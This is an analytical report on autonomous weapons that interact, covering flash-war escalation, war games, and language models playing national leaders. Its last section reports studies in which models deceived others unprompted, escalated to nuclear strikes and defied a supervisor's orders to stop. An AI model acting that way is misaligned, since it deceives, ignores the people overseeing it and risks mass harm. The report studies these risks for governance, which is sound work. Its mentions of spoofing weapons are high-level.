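# Governing Autonomous Weapons That Interact: Oversight, Rules and Circuit Breakers

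## What are interacting autonomous weapons?

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human action once activated. Two such weapons interact when the behaviour of one changes the behaviour of the other. For example, two interceptor drones of the same army may chase the same incoming target and leave a second target alone. When a crewless patrol boat meets a crewless boat from a rival navy, each may react to the other's manoeuvres.

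The US Navy has had automatic guns on its warships since 1980. Such machines are now far more numerous, armed forces are linking them in networks, and opponents are increasingly likely to have them too. The United States is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The worry is that machines that each work as designed could together produce attacks, or a wider war, that no commander intended.

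### Definitions

The definition above follows the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the standing American policy on these weapons. An engagement is one attack by a weapon on one target. The directive defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, such as going from firing warning shots to sinking a ship.

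The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. If an operator picks one tank, or one particular formation of tanks, and the weapon only homes in on it, the weapon is semi-autonomous. A drone sent to find and destroy any tank of a given model is an autonomous weapon, because the operator has chosen only the type of tank and the machine selects which one to attack.

A second set of terms describes the human's role. A human is in the loop when the weapon cannot attack until somebody approves that engagement, and on the loop when the weapon acts by itself while somebody watches and can stop it. Out of the loop means that nobody is watching or that nobody can intervene. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) matches "in the loop" roughly with semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" with those the Pentagon calls operator-supervised. The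 match is inexact because a fire-and-forget missile, for example, counts as semi-autonomous even though nobody may be able to call it back after launch. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) corrects the common misreading that American policy requires a human in the loop. The Pentagon's directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which allows all three arrangements.

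### One gun in three modes

The Phalanx is a radar-guided 20 mm gun that shoots down missiles in the last seconds before they hit a ship. In manual mode, the radar finds and tracks an object, the software classifies it as a threat and signals a recommendation to fire, and the operator, called a human in the loop, fires the gun. In automatic mode, the software selects the target, opens fire and assesses whether the target has been destroyed, while an operator at a control panel, called a human on the loop, can break off the engagement. If the operator leaves the panel and the gun stays in automatic mode, the human is out of the loop, even though the gun itself is unchanged.

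So the label describes the crew and its procedures as much as the machine. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar complaint about attack drones that can switch between human-authorised and machine-executed modes during a mission.

The modes are also harder to tell apart when there is little time to act. The National Research Council's *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001) gives the gun's range as 300 m to 5 km and its rate of fire as 4,500 rounds a minute. A missile flying at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, crosses that zone in about 16 seconds. At 75 rounds a second, the gun fires another 150 rounds if an order to stop comes two seconds late.

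### What is in service in 2026

Automatic missile defences are the best documented kind. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025), written for the US Navy, reports that most large modern warships carry some close-in weapon of this sort, whether a gun, a missile launcher or a hybrid. The Navy also uses a land-based version of its Phalanx gun against rockets and mortar shells. General Dynamics' *Naval Platform Systems* presents Phalanx as the only close-in weapon in service that performs the whole sequence by itself, from search to confirming the kill, a sales claim that this report does not rely on. The early Phalanx worked entirely alone, but the Navy has since connected it to the combat systems that coordinate a ship's other weapons, which matters more for interaction.

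Loitering munitions are drones that circle over an area until they find a target to crash into. Israel had one in the late 1980s, the Harpy, which homes in on radar transmitters. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list newer ones as deployed, including the Russian Lancet and the Turkish Kargu, but they say only that the Lancet "reportedly" has autonomous targeting. An army can use a drone widely without ever switching on its autonomous targeting.

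The Russian V2U is the strongest candidate for a fully autonomous weapon in offensive use. Ukrainian military intelligence published a description of it in June 2025, which Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) repeated with the caveat "if these reports are true". That same month, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* said that drones with machine learning still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, published later by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system in combat and has kept developing it despite civilian casualties.

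Ukrainian technicians found none of the communication parts that an operator would need to control the captured drones, so presumably nobody could stop one after launch. The physical evidence that the drones select their own targets is weaker, since a drone without a radio link might still fly to an object that somebody chose beforehand. CSIS adds observed behaviour, including apparently independent choice of targets, but much of the analysis comes from one side in the war, so "likely" seems about the right level of confidence.

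Ukraine's own attack drones are mostly semi-autonomous under the American definition. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of one such drone, the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, which dozens of Ukrainian units use. A pilot flies the drone, selects a target and waits for the lock, then lets go of the stick while the onboard computer flies up to the last 500 metres. Its maker, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, told NPR that similar image-recognition software can also be used to choose a target, which suggests that a software update may be enough to turn a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one.

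Interceptor drones, which ram or blow up other drones in the air, have grown fastest. Defence24's *Race for the skies* counts about 2,800 Shahed-type attack drones launched against Ukraine in 2023 and more than 41,500 in the first seven months of 2026, or nearly 200 a day. Ukraine counters them with interceptors that cost an estimated $1,000 to $2,000 each. The interceptors destroyed over 3,500 Russian drones in May 2026, according to Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, cited in UNN's *Next-generation interceptors*.

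In June 2026 Ukraine's Ministry of Defence announced in *Next-generation interceptors* that drones were "already autonomously" downing Shaheds, with 95% of the process automated. But by the ministry's own account, the operator watches the targets, picks one and gives the order to attack, so the remaining 5% includes the decision that separates the two categories. 24 Канал's *Українські дрони-перехоплювачі вже автономно збивають "Шахеди"* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the announcement, describes the operator's role the same way and adds that the system went from prototype to successful combat use in under a year.

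In July, РБК-Україна's *В Україні показали роботу першого повністю автономного перехоплювача дронів* (2026) made the bolder claim that the LITAVR is the world's first fully autonomous copter-type interceptor. Defence24 reports that LITAVR drones are in combat use, but a demonstration video does not establish that crews at the front run them without selecting targets. An expert interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* in September thought it was too early to speak of fully autonomous weapons at all. He acknowledged that jamming pushes designers towards autonomy, but said an error on a 200-kilometre flight could turn the drone into a threat to friendly forces or civilians.

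Evidence is thinnest for swarms, groups of drones that coordinate without a person steering each one. CSIS reports that V2U drones fly in groups and appear to use visual markings to stay together. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list one American product with swarm coordination, Shield AI's Hivemind, as deployed. They list a Chinese drone that carries a swarm as demonstrated only. None of this shows a large group dividing up targets by itself in battle.

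### Three kinds of interaction

Autonomous weapons in the same force interact whenever they share airspace, sensors or targets. They have a common goal, but they can fail to coordinate, as when two shoot at the same target or one mistakes another for an enemy. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of what can go wrong when AI systems interact, calls this miscoordination.

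Opposing machines have conflicting goals, and the same survey classifies their failures as conflict. Machines already attack each other, as when an interceptor rams a Shahed, but that encounter ends with the collision. Escalation requires machines that respond to each other's actions. Simmons-Edler and colleagues imagine an autonomous border patrol that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire. If the other side's patrol is also autonomous, the exchange could escalate too quickly for people to intervene. This hypothetical scenario is known as a flash war.

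Weapons also interact with the AI software that advises commanders. This software sorts surveillance data, proposes targets and recommends actions, but does not fire weapons itself. When it makes a mistake, the weapons receive an order that appears sound. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, warn that battle-management software could behave in ways nobody programmed and pass on unreliable intelligence or inaccurate targeting.

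The US Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, surveyed officials on ten Pentagon AI projects for tasks such as target identification and tactical decisions. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on six of the projects said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in the field. Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and identifying risks may just mean that a team is careful, but not knowing whether a system will be monitored is harder to excuse.

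### Why testing machines one at a time is not enough

Suppose ten interceptors each follow the sensible rule "attack the nearest target", and each passes every test alone. If all ten launch from one site against ten incoming drones, they may all fly at the same drone while the other nine get through. This failure comes from the combination of interceptors, not from a malfunction in any one of them, so engineers cannot detect it by testing a single interceptor.

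The number of possible combinations of states grows quickly as machines are added. If a machine can be searching, tracking, attacking, returning or out of contact, testers can put it through all five states. Ten such machines have 5¹⁰ joint states, almost ten million. Many of those are equivalent or harmless, and simulation can cover a good part of the rest, but no test range can. Testers also have to work without the software that runs the opponent's machines, because no rival will share it.

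Errors that are acceptable in isolation can also compound in a network, as Hammond and colleagues point out. If each machine has a 1% chance of misidentifying something on a mission, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error among 100 machines is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A machine that shares its mistaken target with the others spreads the error. But machines with identical software will not err independently, because the same odd shape or unusual lighting may fool all of them at once.

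Hammond and colleagues also concede that groups of advanced AI systems are still rare and often tightly controlled, so this argument rests more on what tests can miss than on recorded disasters. The U.S. Department of Defense directive recognises the problem by requiring testers to analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning behaviour that nobody designed and that arises from the interplay of parts. However, this duty applies to "a given weapon system", and an encounter between two forces involves more than one.

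### Where a safeguard can sit

Safeguards against all this can sit at five levels:

- In the weapon: under the American directive, a weapon that cannot finish an engagement within the intended time and area must break it off or ask an operator.
- In the network: identification friend or foe, a coded radio query and reply, lets a unit recognise friendly aircraft before it fires.
- In the chain of command: a commander sets a weapons control status (hold, tight or free), a standing order on when air defence units may shoot.
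- In a national rule: the Pentagon requires senior officials to approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, though it exempts supervised defences such as the Phalanx when they protect crewed ships from missiles.
- In an agreement between states: two rival navies could tell each other how their crewless vessels signal that they are about to turn back.

### Speed and the time to catch an error

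Most of these safeguards need time, which the weapons are meant to save. *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* (Katola, 2026) reports that faster Russian drones can cut the reaction time of Ukraine's mobile fire groups from about a minute to as little as six seconds. Azhnyuk told NPR that enemy systems can decide in microseconds while human control takes minutes, hours or sometimes days, so a side that refuses to automate its defence has lost. The pressure he describes is real, although he sells such systems and his own drone still waits for a pilot to choose the target.

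A force with a minute to respond to a drone has time for a ten-second approval step, but a force with six seconds does not. Keeping the step means the force will miss the faster drones, while dropping it removes ten seconds in which somebody might have noticed that the target was a friendly aircraft.

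## How could opposing machines escalate a fight that nobody ordered?

In April 2011, two booksellers on Amazon each listed a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology textbook, and the price of the more expensive copy reached $23,698,655.93. In *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen (2011) describes finding the cause by checking the page day after day. Once a day, the first seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the second seller's, slightly undercutting it. Some hours later, the second seller's program set its price at 1.270589 times the first seller's. Eisen guessed that the second seller did not own the book and needed the margin to buy a copy if an order came in.

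Either rule is harmless against a fixed price, because the program adjusts once and stops. Together, the two rules multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, every day. The more expensive copy was priced at $2.2 million when the laboratory first looked, and it reached its peak ten rounds later. If the price started near $135, the climb took about seven weeks, and after the first week the book would still have cost less than $1,000, a high but not absurd price for a textbook.

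After somebody noticed, the price of the cheaper copy dropped to $106.23, and the other program lowered its price to $134.97. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) point out that the episode did no damage because nobody had bought the book, and they use it as evidence that runaway exchanges between programs already happen outside war. The sellers had weeks to catch the problem because their programs changed prices once a day, but weapons that reply to each other's fire could complete a round in seconds.

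### Two reply rules in a toy model

A reply rule is the programmed relation between what a machine detects and how much force it returns. The cycle time is how long the machine needs to detect an act and reply to it. In the following toy model, which describes no real weapon, side A fires *a* shots for every shot it received in the previous cycle, and side B fires *b*. If xₙ and yₙ are the numbers of shots that A and B fire in cycle n, then:

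xₙ₊₁ = a·yₙ and yₙ₊₁ = b·xₙ, so xₙ₊₂ = ab·xₙ

Every two cycles, each side's fire is multiplied by ab. The exchange grows if that product is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1.

Suppose both sides open with one shot and then return 1.2 shots for each one received, in cycles of two seconds. A supervisor who looks at the screen after 20 seconds sees each side firing about six shots per cycle. If a human steps in after 60 seconds, the fight has reached cycle 30. Each side is then firing 1.2³⁰, or about 237, shots per cycle and has fired roughly 1,400 in total, unless its ammunition has run out.

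Other reply rules give very different results after the same minute:

| a | b | Product | Shots per side in cycle 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.44 | 237 |
| 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.05 | 2.1 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.2 |

A machine with a rule of 0.6 fires, on average, three shots for every five it receives. When A's rule is 1.5 and B's is 0.6, A fires about 25 shots and B about 16 before the exchange dies out. Restraint on one side can therefore be enough to end an exchange, even when the other side always returns more fire than it receives.

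But how much restraint B needs depends on A's rule. If A's rule is 1.5, B's must stay below 1/1.5, or about 0.67. B's engineers do not know A's rule, so they cannot tell whether 0.7 is safe. A small error does little harm here, since a product of 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05 leaves each side firing about two shots per cycle after a minute. The fight becomes dangerous when the product is well above 1 and many cycles pass before anybody steps in.

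In the model, either side can also end the fight alone. If A's supervisor orders a halt, B soon has no fire to return and stops too. But A must first absorb the fire already on its way, which after a minute of the 1.2 exchange means hundreds of shots. The supervisor also has to trust that B's weapons only return fire. If they are programmed to attack until the target is destroyed, A could lose its whole force by holding fire.

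The model applies only to weapons that shoot back at the attacker, which many automatic weapons in service do not do. The Phalanx gun, for example, fires at an incoming missile and not at the ship that launched it, so it does not trigger return fire. Altmann and Sauer note that some advanced automatic systems already target the source of incoming fire, and they place these in the grey area between automatic defences and autonomous weapons.

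### How a mistake could start the exchange

Suppose two crewless patrol boats, A and B, from rival navies are near a disputed sea border. B swerves around a floating net, and its gun points at A for a moment. A's software classifies the swerve as the start of an attack run and fires a warning burst. B's sensors correctly register incoming fire, and B shoots back. A is now under attack, so all its later sensor data are consistent with its first, mistaken classification.

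Altmann and Sauer list other false cues that could set off such a sequence, including sun glint that software mistakes for a rocket flame, an unexpected manoeuvre and a malfunction. They are most concerned about a political crisis in which two swarms operate close together. The control software would have a split second to evade or counter-attack, because a side that waits might lose its weapons before it can use them.

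They also argue that armed forces could not test or train for these encounters beforehand. That is a little too strong. Simulated opponents would probably expose some of the worst combinations, but only those that someone on the engineers' side had imagined.

Misidentification can turn two cautious rules into a runaway exchange. Suppose A and B each return 0.9 shots for every shot they count. The product is 0.81, so the exchange fades. If debris and reflections make each side's sensors count five shots for every four fired, each side returns 1.125 shots for every real one. The product rises to about 1.27, almost exactly the figure that drove up the price of the book, and the exchange grows because of the sensor error alone, with both rules unchanged.

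An enemy could produce such errors on purpose. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), distinguishes spoofing, or feeding a machine false data, from behavioural hacking, or exploiting what the machine predictably does. An enemy who knows that a patrol boat returns fire automatically could use a cheap decoy to draw its fire, emptying its magazine or making its owner look like the aggressor. Similarly, once Eisen could predict the booksellers' prices to several digits, he and the people he talked to began thinking about how to exploit them.

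Keeping software secret makes surprises more likely when opposing machines meet, but CNAS observes that an opponent can exploit a machine whose behaviour is predictable. A navy that published its reply rule would help its rival avoid an accidental exchange, but would also show the rival how to provoke one. The navy might reasonably disclose a few signals and limits and keep the rest secret, although the rival would then have to decide whether to believe what the navy disclosed.

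People can also misread the exchange afterwards. An article in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, describes how errors between people and machines can lead to escalation, especially when the other side thinks they were deliberate. In the patrol boat example, B's commanders know that A fired first, but they don't know about the misclassified swerve. If A's government blames the software, they would expect the same explanation from a government that had ordered the attack.

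A human crew might have misread the swerve too. But Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, thinks crews have an advantage. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity, that a commander can tell people to defend themselves but not start a war, and they can work out roughly what that means. He is less sure that software would understand the consequences in the same way, though he says it might. His interviewer suggested that language models could take the stakes into account. They may, but a system that needs several seconds to do so loses some of the speed that an armed force would have bought it for.

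### Fear of striking second

In the toy model, each side only responds to the other. A real commander, or software a commander has approved, may also attack because the other side seems about to. The economist Thomas Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Each side is tempted to strike first partly because it believes the other is tempted too. This can happen even if neither side wants a war, as long as being struck first is much worse than striking first and each side knows the other faces the same choice.

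The temptation to attack first depends on the weapons, as an invented example shows. A force expects to lose 20 of its 100 drones if it attacks first, 80 if the enemy does, and none if nobody attacks. If it puts the chance of an enemy attack at p, it expects to lose 80p drones by waiting, so attacking first looks better once p exceeds 20/80, or 25%. If faster swarms raise the loss from being struck first to 90 and reduce the loss from attacking first to 10, the threshold falls to 10/90, or about 11%. A force that knows its opponent is making the same calculation has reason to raise its own estimate of p.

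The example leaves out everything after the first strike, including retaliation and the political damage from having started a war, which push the threshold back up. But it shows why Altmann and Sauer worry about premeditated attacks as well as accidents. They give three reasons why autonomous weapons would make striking first more attractive: no soldiers on board are at risk, the machines can be cheap and disposable, and a swarm that arrives from many directions is hard to stop. They concede that none of these alone would be radically new, and that a low price does not by itself make anyone more likely to use a weapon. But they think the combination creates a strong incentive to attack first.

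Horowitz has made a related argument about speed for several years. GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, the summary of a talk based on his research, says autonomous weapons could affect stability by speeding up operations and reducing human control over battlefield choices. In the toy model, the cycle time represents speed, and the 60 seconds before anybody steps in represent the loss of control. NTI's *Risky Business*, an account of a seminar at which Horowitz spoke, adds that fighting at machine speed can bring a quicker defeat as well as a quicker victory.

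A government that expects to lose a war quickly may prepare to act faster, including with nuclear weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) describes how leaders might fear that a conventional war would be over before they could make a considered decision about nuclear use. They might then adopt launch on warning, which means firing before the enemy's warheads land, or pre-delegation, which means authorizing subordinate commanders in advance to fire. In this scenario, people choose a more dangerous posture because they expect machines to leave them too little time to decide, even though no machine launches a nuclear weapon.

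### The name and the argument

In a "flash war", the escalation would be fully automatic. The term comes from the "flash crash" of May 2010, when trading programs worsened a sudden collapse in American share prices. Scharre draws the analogy in his interview with 80,000 Hours, but notes that a stock exchange can suspend trading, whereas there is no good way to call a timeout in war. CNAS likewise says that war has no arbiter and that armed forces will have to build their own fail-safes.

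Scharre expects competition to increase the danger. He cites Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who asked how the United States should respond if competitors used machines that made faster but bad decisions. Each side might prefer to keep people in control but still speed up because it expects the other to. Scharre thinks armed forces can still choose how to use the technology, and he expects human judgement to remain valuable, particularly in controlling escalation.

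He also thinks the large-scale version, in which thousands of drones on each side respond to each other along a whole front, is several decades away. Loitering munitions and interceptors have spread quickly in Ukraine, so a smaller version could come sooner. But more drones do not by themselves make a flash war more likely, because some, such as the Shahed, do not respond to the other side's machines. Altmann and Sauer likewise accept that their mechanism would not operate against an adversary without autonomous weapons.

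### Flight times, magazines and politicians

The simplest objection to the flash war is that missiles and drones take time to arrive. A drone flying at 50 metres a second needs 200 seconds to cover 10 km. If the other side replies only after being hit, a supervisor who needs a minute can step in before the first reply. A missile at 300 metres a second covers the same distance in 33 seconds, so one full cycle fits within that minute. The toy model's two-second cycle corresponds to the same missile fired from 600 metres, which is very close for two warships but not for small boats or drones.

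The distance between the two sides therefore greatly changes the result. With rules of 1.2 on both sides and a ten-second cycle, each side is firing about three shots per cycle after a minute, compared with 237 with a two-second cycle. Altmann and Sauer similarly explain that people could double-check false nuclear alarms during the Cold War because ballistic missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers took hours.

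However, flight time slows the exchange only if the other side waits for the impact. If radar detects the launch, software can reply within seconds, so both sides could have many missiles in the air before any of them lands. The minutes of flight would then help only if the missiles can still receive and carry out a command to abort. The "use them or lose them" pressure therefore matters a great deal to the argument, because a force that is confident its weapons will survive the first salvo can wait for the impact and find out what happened.

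Launchers also run out of ammunition. In the 1.2 exchange, a launcher with 100 shots is empty after about 32 seconds, well before the supervisor arrives, so the figure of 237 shots per cycle is a calculation, not a forecast. This is a good objection to the idea of unlimited growth but a weaker one to the idea of an unwanted war, because 100 missiles could sink several ships and the survivors would have none left to face the enemy. Their commanders might well ask for reinforcements or for a strike on the enemy's base.

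The political objection is that although machines on patrol can fight each other, widening a war normally means moving forces, choosing new targets and accepting new risks, and governments keep those decisions for themselves. Horowitz gives a reason to expect governments to keep doing so, because leaders dislike tying their own hands and want to control escalation, above all where nuclear weapons are involved. Armed forces also want weapons that work, not ones that start fights by accident. Horowitz adds that war plans already allow for a rapid conventional defeat, so such a defeat need not undermine nuclear deterrence, although shared command systems for nuclear and conventional forces complicate this.

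The political objection seems to me the strongest of the three against the idea that machines could conduct a war from start to finish. It is less reassuring about a local exchange that machines start and people then widen. A government that has lost several ships in half a minute may have to decide what to do under public pressure, without knowing whether the attack was deliberate, and while the rest of its fleet appears to be in danger. Human control over that decision is a safeguard only if the people who make it have time to find out what happened.

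Nobody has the data to estimate how likely this kind of escalation is. An estimate would require knowing how often opposing machines will meet at close range, how often they will misread each other and what their reply rules are, which armed forces do not publish. Horowitz writes that the evidence about AI in nuclear forces does not yet support even a weak empirical claim about its effect on stability. The flash war argument establishes a possible mechanism, but its likelihood depends on choices that designers and commanders mostly have yet to make.

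### Cyber attacks, directed energy and close range

The physical limits are weakest where an attack arrives almost at once. This is clearest with cyber attacks, because distance hardly matters and a program can run again without using up ammunition. An automated defence that disables the apparent source of an attack could also hit the wrong party, since attackers often work through other people's computers. The effects may then spread beyond the original target. If they reached a network that supports nuclear command, the other side could take them for preparation for a first strike. Software still can't strike back at just any target, because an attacker usually needs to have found a way into the network beforehand.

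Directed-energy weapons, such as lasers and high-power microwaves, reach their targets at the speed of light, covering 10 km in about 33 microseconds, so sensors and software determine the cycle time. They use electricity instead of ammunition and can keep firing as long as they have power and cooling. A laser may still have to stay on the target for some time to damage it, and clouds or the horizon can block the beam. Jamming is similarly fast and destroys nothing, but a drone that loses its radio link may respond as though an attack had begun.

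Conventional weapons at short range come closest to the toy model. Small crewless boats in a narrow strait, or two swarms over the same stretch of front, could be a few hundred metres apart, so shots would arrive within a second or two. The machines still have limited ammunition, and a fight between them need not kill anyone, which makes it easier for both governments to back down. That advantage disappears if a crewed ship or a border post is within range.

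Armed forces also have the strongest reasons to automate in these areas. Altmann and Sauer quote Work as saying in 2016, while still in office, that the United States would delegate authority only in things "that go faster than human reaction time", such as cyber or electronic warfare. In those cases, a supervisor has the least time to catch a mistake. Work also conceded that the United States might have to reconsider how to compete if a competitor were more willing to delegate to machines.

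## What do war games, simulations and near misses show?

As of October 2026, nobody has publicly documented a flash war between autonomous weapons. The evidence is indirect and comes from people playing out invented crises, language models playing national leaders, and a real American operation that began with a chatbot error.

The clean record is weak evidence of safety, because opposing machines may rarely have met. If an event has not happened in n independent trials, a statistical rule of thumb puts its chance per trial below 3/n, with 95% confidence. A thousand close encounters without escalation between weapons that return fire would put the chance of escalation below 0.3% per encounter. After ten, it could still be about one in four. Nobody publishes a count of such encounters, and the machines that meet most often in Ukraine, interceptors and Shaheds, do not exchange fire, so the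 number of relevant trials may be close to zero.

### RAND's game of thinking machines

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), from the American research organisation RAND, describes the war game closest to this subject. The game set China against the United States and allies such as Japan and South Korea in a future East Asia where all of them had large numbers of autonomous systems.

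The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research foundation, described the game move by move. China announced that it would impose its will on the region. The Americans responded with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, the central AI system that advised Chinese commanders. The carrier was too old-fashioned for this to matter much. Japan and the United States then held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, with the missile defences on their warships set to fully autonomous, and China only watched.

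Next, China's AI sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The Americans could not see the point of the blockade, which failed. China moved on to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. Japan and the United States then sank a Chinese submarine with people on board, causing the first deaths of the game. China fired missiles at the fleets around the islands. The fleets withdrew with damage and casualties, and China declared victory. The American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese carriers if the game had continued.

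RAND reports that the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, in which a side acts on purpose without realising that the other will treat the act as escalation. Accidental escalation starts with an event nobody intended, such as a malfunction.

But speed had little to do with the turning points in the Foundation's account. The Americans misunderstood a blockade that a machine had planned. China may have thought its submarine campaign was low-risk because the targets had no crews. The decision to sink the crewed submarine came after Japan and the United States had concluded that China's behaviour was unacceptable, which sounds like a discussion among people. So the game is better evidence that machines confuse the other side than that they act too fast for it to respond. A tabletop game is also a poor way to test speed, because the players need minutes to discuss moves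 that weapons would make in seconds.

Players also changed their weapons' autonomy settings to signal resolve. This may be a poor signal, because a crew can switch a missile defence system to automatic without any visible change on the outside. A real opponent might learn of the new setting only when the weapon fired.

RAND also concluded that escalation is less likely, and mistakes do less harm, when people make most of the decisions and machines make up most of the force. People have time to reconsider, and losing a drone gives a government less reason to retaliate than losing a crew. The most dangerous combination is machines making the decisions while people are in the line of fire. China came close to that in the game because it trusted its AI with many decisions but still had crewed submarines.

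The safer combination left Japan and the United States reacting for much of the game, while China chose when to escalate. If the same thing happened in a real crisis, a government might abandon human control of its weapons because it was losing the initiative, even though the controls were working.

One game cannot show that its result would hold with other players, who might have ended the crisis after the failed blockade. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Yuna Wong, the study's lead author, describes a good game as one that raises questions about what just happened and leads to insights the players had not thought of. Her game did that, but testing those insights takes a different kind of study.

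### An experiment with 29 players

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* objects that claims about flash wars and AI instability rest on literature reviews, scenarios and illustrative games. To test one such claim, CSIS ran two tabletop exercises in early 2023 as a randomised experiment. The 29 players each had at least ten years of national security experience. They played Green, a fictional nuclear power whose ally, Orange, had a maritime dispute with another nuclear power, Purple.

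CSIS assigned the players at random to two groups in separate rooms. Both groups received the same information about the crisis, the military balance and Green's objectives, but only one learned how far Purple had built AI into its armed forces and government. In the first round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24 (six diplomatic, six informational, six military and six economic).

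The two groups' choices did not differ significantly, and every player used more than one kind of response. In the discussions, players who did not know Purple's capabilities showed more interest in diplomacy, because they wanted to find out what they were facing. Both groups worried that Purple's automated warning systems might mistake extra reconnaissance flights for preparations to attack.

The result counts against the idea that a rival's AI by itself pushes experienced officials towards force, but a sample of 29 would miss quite large effects. If nine of 15 players in one room had chosen a military strike and only four of 14 in the other, the rate in the first room would have been about double that in the second. Yet chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 14% of the time, well above the usual 5% cut-off for significance. The players also talked to each other, so their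 choices were not fully independent and the effective sample was smaller than 29.

The design also excluded the feedback loop behind a flash war, in which each side reacts to the other. CSIS had fixed Purple's moves in advance, so Purple escalated in every round whatever Green did. In the second round it fired cruise missiles at Orange's bases, and in the third it attacked Green's early-warning radars and satellites and threatened to use nuclear weapons. Fixing Purple's moves made the players' choices easy to compare. But the experiment varied what people knew about a rival's AI and left out weapons that respond to each other, so CSIS goes well beyond its evidence when it concludes that AI "does not pose risks on its own".

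CSIS also argues that software trained on past crises would be unlikely to predict war, since wars are rare and most reconnaissance flights lead to nothing. This is plausible for a system that warns a government about an enemy's intentions, but less reassuring for a patrol boat under fire, whose software has to respond to an attack that has already begun. CSIS does not rule out flash wars. It expects a lack of intelligence about a rival's algorithms to make escalation more likely once fighting has begun, which is when opposing weapons would be most likely to meet.

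### Language models as heads of state

Other researchers have replaced the human players with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarises the two studies that did most to start the debate. In the first, Rivera and colleagues (2024) prompted a language model to act as a military or foreign policy decision-maker for each of eight simulated nations. The models could choose actions ranging from sending messages and negotiating trade agreements to launching cyberattacks and nuclear strikes, and a separate model described the consequences.

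All five models tested, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, showed a statistically significant initial escalation, some of it sudden and hard to predict. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, and violent or nuclear actions were rare, though they occurred with most of the models. Rare actions can become likely over a long game. If each of eight nations had a 0.5% chance of a violent act per turn, the chance of at least one within 20 turns would be 1 − 0.995¹⁶⁰, or about 55%.

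Those models are now several generations old, so their exact scores are mainly of historical interest. Xu and colleagues (2025) found similar behaviour in 12 newer models, including o1 and o3-mini, which work through a problem at length before answering. According to Fujimoto and Benz, the models took catastrophic actions and deceived others without being told to, and stronger reasoning did not prevent this. Models also launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, which would matter for any safeguard that depends on a language model obeying a command to stop.

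Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) tests newer models in simulated nuclear crises and examines how they justify their moves. The outcome of many matches depended on what the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn called escalation dominance, the ability to make a credible threat to go one step further, so that the opponent has to back down. In one passage Claude, playing a declining great power, judged that its opponent was willing to accept higher risks, recognised the spiral and de-escalated. In another it chose an "Expanded Nuclear Campaign", reasoning that it had more power than its opponent and could not risk looking weak.

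GPT-5.2 often held back in open-ended scenarios, which let its opponents keep the advantage. Payne takes this as support for Kahn's view that the side more willing to escalate gains leverage, as long as the escalation stays under control. The support is weaker than it looks, because the models have presumably learned from a large literature on nuclear strategy that includes Kahn and his followers. Models on both sides may follow that literature's advice without showing that the advice is right.

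AI players sometimes escalate less than people do. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) compared an American security council run by AI with one run by people in a simulated crisis over Taiwan. The human council chose not to defend the outlying islands of Kinmen and Matsu by force, but it sent escorted ships through the Chinese blockade and told China that it considered an attack on an American satellite an act of war. The AI council was more cautious. China invaded Taiwan when it faced the AI council but backed down when it faced the human one.

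With so few games this could easily be luck, but it resembles Payne's result and the passive position of Japan and the United States in RAND's game. In all three, the more restrained side left its opponent free to press further. In the toy model of return fire, however, restraint on one side can be enough to end an exchange. These results are compatible because a machine that only returns fire stops when its opponent stops shooting, while a government with territorial aims may press on.

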